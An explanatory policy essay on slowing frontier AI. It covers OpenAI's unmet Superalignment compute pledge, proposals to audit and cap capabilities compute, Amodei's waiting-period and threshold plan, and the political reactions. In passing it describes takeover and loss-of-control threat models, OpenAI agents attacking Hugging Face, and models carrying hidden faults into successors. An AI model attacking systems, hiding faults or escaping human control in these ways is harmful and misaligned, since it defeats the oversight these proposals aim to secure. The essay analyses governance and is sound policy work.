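In July 2023, OpenAI had made its own pledge to give 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team called Superalignment. The team was to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. The company warned that such AI could disempower or even wipe out humanity, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

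This promise would have been hard to audit. One person told reporters that OpenAI never settled whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent a year (Quartz). The promise also covered only computing power "secured so far", so the amount stayed fixed while the company grew. By one estimate, OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year (You). If its computing power grew as quickly, a fifth of what it had in July 2023 would be less than 1 per cent of what it had three years later.

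OpenAI apparently failed to keep its pledge, even on a modest reading of it. In May 2024 Fortune (2024) cited about six people familiar with the team, who said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team never received its 20 per cent. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarizes a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent.

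Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into the company's wider research (Goldman, 2024). Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including co-founder John Schulman.

Within weeks of dissolving the Superalignment team, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee led by its chief executive, Sam Altman (Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). A committee can review decisions, but it does not replace a research team. The 2026 monitoring, with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, is probably the closest to what OpenAI had promised. However, it supervises today's models, whereas the Superalignment team was supposed to find ways of controlling later ones.

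Unlike the genome programme's ethicists, OpenAI's researchers had no law to appeal to, nor any contract or published accounts.

### Why the order of inventions matters

Safety's share of the budget determines how much safety research gets done, but timing also matters. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, especially those that guard against the dangers of other technologies. This approach, now usually called differential technology development, does not require slowing technology as a whole.

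An invented example shows why the order of advances can matter more than their total speed. Suppose a company will make two advances in capability, each with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one safety advance, which halves that chance for each later capability advance. It will finish all three by the same date, whatever the order. If the safety advance comes first, the total risk is 19 per cent. If it comes between the other two, the risk is 28 per cent, and if it comes last, 36 per cent.

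The scientists at Asilomar applied similar reasoning when they made the riskiest experiments wait for rigorously tested, weakened bacteria. Gan's model expresses it as a formula for the risk at any moment:

risk = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

State risk builds up for as long as people use a system of a given ability, because each month brings new chances of misuse or failure. Step risk comes from each advance in ability, however quickly it happens. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.7 in *S* halves the risk from then on. Knowledge gained earlier therefore reduces more of the later risk.

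Gan's estimates favour giving safety a larger share of computing power early on over keeping its share constant. Gan takes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, in which the chance of losing control of AI is 75 per cent if development runs at full speed with 5 per cent of computing power going to safety. Raising safety's share to a constant 14.8 per cent reduces the chance to 58 per cent. Starting with more than a third and then tapering off reduces it to 51 per cent, at the same cost to customers. These probabilities depend on the assumed 75 per cent, but early spending also does better when Gan assumes an initial risk of 25 per cent.

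The main practical difficulty is telling in advance which technologies will protect people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, grew partly out of safety research. It also made ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract an enormous audience, which drew more money into capabilities research. The Collingridge dilemma applies to protective inventions too, because their side effects are hard to foresee.

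### Accounting for every computing job

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project published a more detailed plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). It calls for companies to publish audited accounts of their computing power and then move much of it out of capabilities research. Such accounts would be new; in a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic told investors that it plans computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

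The plan's own website, by Dean and Larsen (2026), describes the procedure:

1. The company logs every job with the chips and hours it used. For a research job, the log also records its owner, code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. For customer use, it records whether the company later trains on the results.
2. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs, after converting different chips to a common unit. Any work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. The company also estimates how many chips were idle.
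3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and short descriptions of about 30 projects that it says do not improve capabilities. It picks these at random, with larger projects more likely to appear.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The random sample would deter large-scale mislabelling better than small-scale mislabelling. If a fraction *f* of the supposedly harmless computing is really capabilities research, the chance that a sample of 30 projects includes at least one such project is 1 − (1 − *f*)^30. That chance is 96 per cent if a tenth of the computing is mislabelled and 45 per cent if a fiftieth is. Readers would also have to recognize the project from the company's own description.

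Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures into the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later into financial reports, where false statements carry heavier liability. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any plan to slow AI needs such disclosures, because a company could otherwise follow the rules on the chips that auditors see and break them on others.

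Once the accounts exist, companies or governments could cap capabilities research. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with an invented company:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that also feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Automated checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

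The change raises other research, which includes safety, from 6 to 37 per cent of the company's research computing. Capabilities research goes from using 16 times as much computing power as other research to using about 1.7 times as much. The 6 per cent happens to match Anthropic's figure for safety, and the 37 per cent slightly exceeds the third that Bengio and colleagues asked for.

However, 32 of the 45 percentage points that capabilities research loses go to serving customers, and only 7 go to other research. The plan would slow capabilities research more than it would expand safety research. Serving more customers would bring in revenue, which should make the change easier for a company to accept.

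### A delay of about a year

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. By this term they mean rapid improvement once AI systems do most of the work of building better ones. They think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to agree on a more lasting policy. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

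Gan's formula for the speed of research allows a rough check. Suppose the critical period would last 18 months at full speed, and research capacity doubles every 12 months as companies add chips. Cutting the capabilities share from 66 per cent (the example's 64, plus the 2 that feeds training) to 15 reduces the speed to *m* = √(15/66), or about 48 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. The period then lasts *t* months, where

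*m* × (2^(*t*/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1

This gives *t* ≈ 27 months, a delay of about nine months. If computing power did not grow, halving the speed would roughly double the period, but the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. The result is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate but is hardly independent confirmation, because Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project.

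Gan also asks whether computing power for safety should come from capabilities research or from customers. When capabilities research already has most of the chips, taking one more percentage point from it causes little delay. On Gan's main assumptions, capabilities research becomes the better source once it uses more than 64 per cent of computing power, however much customers can use. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, which supports taking the chips from capabilities research. But that figure includes free users and some internal use, and OpenAI's research share in 2025 was only about half. The answer could therefore differ between companies.

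In December 2026 a California senator introduced SB 27, which would cap the percentage of computing power that very large developers may use for frontier research from April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would apply to companies that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in a year and trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. The bill also includes a waiting period before a company may use a new model in its own research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two members of the group, elifland and romeo (2026), rate caps as about equal to or slightly better than such waiting periods.

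### Relabelled and mixed research

American agencies overstated their nanotechnology safety research even without a legal minimum to meet. An AI company under a cap would have much more to gain from relabelling its work as safety research.

Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. For example, it could run forbidden experiments on chips outside the logged system. Staff might also describe borderline projects generously without thinking of it as deception. Dean and Larsen believe stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all computing power, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capabilities research could be using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent over the limit.

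Research that improves both safety and capabilities is harder to deal with, because a company can count it as safety work without lying. A company required to do a minimum amount of safety research could choose only work that also improves its products. Larsen and Dean prevent this by counting all mixed work as capabilities research. But research that makes models both safer and more useful would then have to compete for chips with research that only makes them more useful. That could discourage some valuable safety research, including work that companies would be keen to adopt.

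Regulators would benefit from knowing how often safety work also improves capabilities. In Gan's tests of fixed safety shares, not knowing this raised the chance of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points compared with an informed choice. Not knowing how productive safety work was raised it by at most 0.15 points when that work did not improve capabilities. If safety work does improve capabilities, a given safety share delays progress less and costs customers less, so an informed regulator could require a larger share.

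### Whether safety research could use the money

More chips help only if researchers have good ideas to test on them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If safety research works the same way, raising its share of computing from 6 to 33 per cent with the same staff would only slightly more than double its productivity.

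Training more specialists takes years, but AI could fill part of the gap. IT之家 reported that Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Safety researchers who rely on such help would need to check it carefully, because the models may have the same faults the researchers are trying to find.

Returns also diminish as safety's share grows. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because companies learn from watching the models they have released, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. On those assumptions, doubling the share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Doubling the speed of learning would take nine times the original share, or 45 per cent of the company's computing power. Gan did not measure these values,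 and a breakthrough could make additional research much more productive. They still suggest that the first few percentage points would do more good than the last few, so a smaller increase would still help even if safety's share never reached a third.

Some problems need time more than money. Researchers cannot find out in one year how people behave after five years of relying on AI agents, however many chips they have. The AI Futures Project estimates that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, even if AI speeds up the safety research (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). On that view, a larger share of one or two years' computing power would not be enough.

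Extra time is useful only if people learn from it. In Gan's model, moving chips from capabilities research to safety research increases the danger if the safety research produces no knowledge, because progress slows and people spend more months using systems that are no safer than before.

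## Slowing capability gains until safety catches up

Giving safety research more chips slows capability gains only if those chips are taken from capabilities research. Other proposals would slow capabilities research directly, so that safety work, testing and law have time to catch up. In 2023 supporters of a slowdown asked for a six-month pause, but no leading company paused. By November 2026 the head of one leading company was asking Congress to limit how soon a new model may help build the next one, and was trying a weaker version of that limit at his own company.

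### Two open letters

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted companies and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July.

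The pause proposed in 2023 would have lasted about as long as the 1974 pause in gene splicing. But the scientists who called for the 1974 pause ran laboratories that had to observe it, while few of the people who signed the 2023 proposal worked on the models they wanted to stop.

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from employees of frontier AI companies, 1,386 of whom have signed it. It appeared in late July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within hours, according to Fortune (2026).

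These signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and that nobody has the means to do it. They asked the US government to back an international project to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They turned to a government because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

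The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the first criticisms, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. The companies could do so only by acting together, and competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves. The criticism applies better to preparation, because nothing prevented the companies from designing a way to slow down. One signatory, John Schulman, wrote that he would like them to start before the government got involved.

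### What self-improvement does to a fixed delay

The 2026 signatories were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. If AI speeds up its own development, more progress will happen each year during a lawmakers' delay of fixed length. Every halving of the doubling time squares the growth during the delay. For example, an ability that doubles every 7 months grows 3.3-fold during a 12-month delay. If the doubling time falls to 3.5 months, the ability grows 11-fold during the same delay, and if it halves again, 116-fold. To hold the growth at 3.3-fold, lawmakers would have to cut the delay to six months and then to three.

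Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code entering Anthropic's internal repositories by May 2026, up from single digits before early 2025, according to Fudan University's summary of a report that Anthropic published in June. More code does not necessarily mean faster progress. In the summer, the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) found conflicting evidence on whether progress had sped up. Anthropic's tests suggested that its recent models had started a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no speed-up as of August.

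The evidence has since become stronger. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which nearly halves the doubling time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). Nobody knows how far the effect will go. IFP notes that a shortage of data could hold progress back, or that gains in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work.

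### Three steps and five principles

Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 and still thinks it made little sense then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he explains that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

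This is a good argument about alignment research, but the 2023 letter also asked for safety protocols, and those did not depend on studying more capable models. Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, just as a six-month pause would have ended.

Two events of the summer of 2026 changed Amodei's mind. AI had begun to advance much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

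1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, China above all, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

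On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned this plan into an outline for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, an investor's newsletter. These companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.

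The fourth principle, the most novel, would require a company that trained a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve later ones, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei accepts that AI has helped with routine parts of AI research for years, and wants to prevent only the extreme case, in which models build their own successors without human understanding.

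A waiting period limits how often the feedback loop can run. If each new model has to wait 90 days before it helps with the next, the loop can run at most four times a year, however capable the models become. A 14-day wait allows up to 26 rounds. Testers can also use the time to look for hidden faults before a model influences its successor. But people and older models can continue to help with research during the wait.

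The rule would also be fairly easy to evade in its present form. A company could improve its systems in many small steps, none of which made them "significantly" more capable. If the law exempted safety research, inspectors would have to separate it from capabilities research, and much research contributes to both.

Under the fifth principle, a model that reached a set capability threshold could not be trained further or used unless its safety and security had improved to match. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei is also open to limits on computing power, but prefers these thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer. A company may proceed once it meets the safety conditions, whereas a computing cap would apply regardless of its safety record.

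Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks computing caps are the better tool for now. An auditor can count chips, but nobody can yet reliably measure whether a model is safe enough to cross a threshold. METR's reviewers had trouble deciding whether Anthropic's July models had reached the company's threshold for automated research. A government that blocked a model on such evidence would face a lawsuit. If it gave the company the benefit of the doubt instead, its rule would block very little.

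### What Anthropic did without a law

Amodei announced several voluntary steps in the same essay. Whenever Anthropic finishes a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable, though it may still use it for safety and security work. He called the wait an experiment and said it might lengthen, but it is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he recommends requiring by law.

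Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wants to make the finished model harder to steal and better aligned. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already transferred dozens of technical staff from its capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now following. Staff have found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in the company's systems.

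Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. The pause applies to models the company has already trained, unlike the six-week delay, which affects a model it has not yet trained. Some news reports treated the two as the same measure.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As a way of gaining time for safety, it may be worth very little. Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the later training run starts from a better recipe. The 14-day wait does more, if the company keeps to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement:

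| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. The second row rests on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, however small. Even so, the figures show that a measure's cost to a company is a poor predictor of how much time the measure gains.

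Investors seemed untroubled. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before, and its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated all weekend, but it doesn't support the idea that shareholders will punish any delay.

### Narrower and broader designs

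IFP would slow only the most dangerous work, and only once it becomes dangerous. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would lead it to move chips and staff to new applications of existing AI, or to research that makes further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP thinks this design could appeal to people who don't expect explosive progress, because they would expect no company to reach the thresholds.

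It has not yet proposed any thresholds, and the companies' own if-then commitments show how hard it is to write good ones. For now it recommends 23 preparatory measures that would be useful even if the risks prove small. Under these measures, Congress would give the federal centre that tests AI models at least $84 million a year, and a public-private group would build a data centre where outsiders could verify what the chips are doing.

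The AI Futures Project would act sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four options and think the US government could impose the simplest with almost no preparation:

- A temporary pause on all improvement, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, so that anyone could see if they had used it to advance capabilities.
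- A waiting period of perhaps nine months before a model may help with AI research.
- A legal ceiling on risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company.

They consider the last option the best in principle and the hardest to carry out. Much depends on where the ceiling is set. With their example of 1 per cent existential risk a month, a company that stayed just below the ceiling for a year would run a total risk of about 11 per cent, which is a higher risk of death than almost any other industry may legally impose even on its own customers.

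| Proposal | When it would apply | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter of March 2023 | At once | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| Amodei's waiting period | After training a much more capable model | Wait 60–90 days before using it to improve later models |
| Amodei's thresholds | When a model reaches a set level of ability | Hold it back until safety and security match |
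| Institute for Progress | When automated research becomes dangerous | Move chips and staff to applications or safety |
| AI Futures Project | As soon as the government orders it | Pause, then accept minimum computing shares or a nine-month wait |

### Agreement among rivals, refusal in Washington

Most of Amodei's competitors welcomed his September essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google all responded favourably within days, according to 정 (2026), *AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*. OpenAI had already paused some training in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported then that the companies had all settled on the milder word "pacing" and that none of them was stopping. OpenAI's pauses in August and September both followed failures of its own, whereas Anthropic says no incident caused its six-week delay.

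Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly disagreed. In August he had said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but by mid-September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to Dina (2026), *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Speaking after Amodei at a conference in San Francisco on 15 September, he argued that safety is an engineering problem, so companies need not choose between safety and speed. He said they should test thoroughly and not release a product that fails, and he saw no need for new laws.

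Huang's rule would not have prevented the summer's breaches, because they happened during testing, before any decision about release. He also has a commercial interest in opposing a slowdown, since a slower industry might buy fewer of Nvidia's chips. That does not make him wrong, and the leaders who favour pacing have commercial interests too, but his are at least as obvious as theirs.

President Trump called the risks of AI a "hoax" and the efforts to limit it a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reported. Two weeks later he hosted the signing of the voluntary White House accord, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that his officials were considering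 whether to make it binding. Congress was divided and inactive that autumn. Democrats have since won a majority, and their leader in the House has promised to make AI regulation a priority, but any bill will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### China and the limits of acting alone

Trump also said a slowdown would benefit China. Chinese state media saw the proposed slowdown as an American plan to contain China, and European governments ruled out a halt, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*.

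Amodei and the AI Futures Project reply that the United States has room to slow down. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and wants tighter controls on chip exports to protect it. Lifland and colleagues add that Chinese developers learn from American models by training on their answers or stealing their methods. They argue that slower American progress would therefore slow China too, though nobody has measured by how much.

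On these figures, a 60–90-day wait would use up at most 3.5 to 5 months of the lead, even if China did not slow down. The United States could probably give up that much of its lead, but little more. No American lead is long enough for the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary, and he criticizes Amodei for saying so little about an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research now to show China that the United States was serious, negotiate, and resume slowly only if the talks failed.

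Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If so, domestic rules might provide a useful part of that time. If the research needs longer, as Lifland thinks, the rules are worth having mostly as practice and as an opening offer in negotiations.

Amodei's combination of export controls and cooperation has its own difficulty, because Chinese officials have good reason to doubt that American safety proposals are only about safety while the United States is denying China chips. Still, the two governments made a small start during a Chinese state visit in September, when they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

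### Who gains from a slower race

Dave Karpf, an American scholar of political communication, believes that Amodei means what he writes but advises against trusting him to set the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down, and that the September proposals would require rivals to do what Anthropic already did. He expects embedded evaluators to fail as the accountants at Enron did, because people who work among far better-paid colleagues will eventually apply for jobs there. He also argues that only a government can give evaluators real authority.

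The proposals would suit a leading company in one respect, since companies would stay in roughly the same order if they all waited 90 days. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But rivals would have little reason to agree if waiting weakened their position.

The November essay addresses some of Karpf's objections. It proposes compulsory testing and government power to stop Anthropic's own training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation mainly for protection would ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz objects instead that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by staying in front, and that its standards are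 still far too low to justify this.

Some former allies share that view. On the day of the company's stock market debut, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. The speakers included a former employee who had resigned over safety.

### What a delay would cost

Slower progress also delays any benefits from AI. Amodei takes this delay seriously because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

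Most of the designs try to preserve public access to AI. A waiting period restricts how a company uses a new model in its own research, so customers could use the model from the first day. IFP and the AI Futures Project would both move computing power towards customers. Amodei estimated in September that people were getting only 5 to 10 per cent of the value that existing AI could provide, so they could gain plenty without a more capable model. Anthropic's pause in releases, by contrast, keeps finished models from the people who would use them. Waiting periods would also delay later models that might find new cures.

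The disagreement depends largely on how likely each side thinks human extinction is, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that pacing postponed it by four months. About two million more people would die because of the delay. Counting only the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than one in 4,000. Someone who puts that chance at several per cent would readily accept the delay, provided that the extra time really does make AI safer. Huang puts the chance at zero, at least until 2030, so on his view no delay could be justified.

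### Whether anyone would use the time

Amodei asked what anyone would do with the extra months proposed in the 2023 letter. Anthropic can point to the staff it has moved and the security faults it has fixed, so even a few weeks may be useful to companies.

Governments need longer to act. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The EU needed more than four years to put its duties on general-purpose models in place, so five more months would make little difference to a parliament starting from nothing.

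A few months could matter a great deal to a government that had prepared. EU negotiators agreed on the ban on nudification tools about four months after the outcry over Grok, because a suitable bill was already before them. This is the best argument for the July statement's modest request and for IFP's list of preparatory measures. Under both, governments would build the tests, legal powers and means of verification before anyone decides to slow down.
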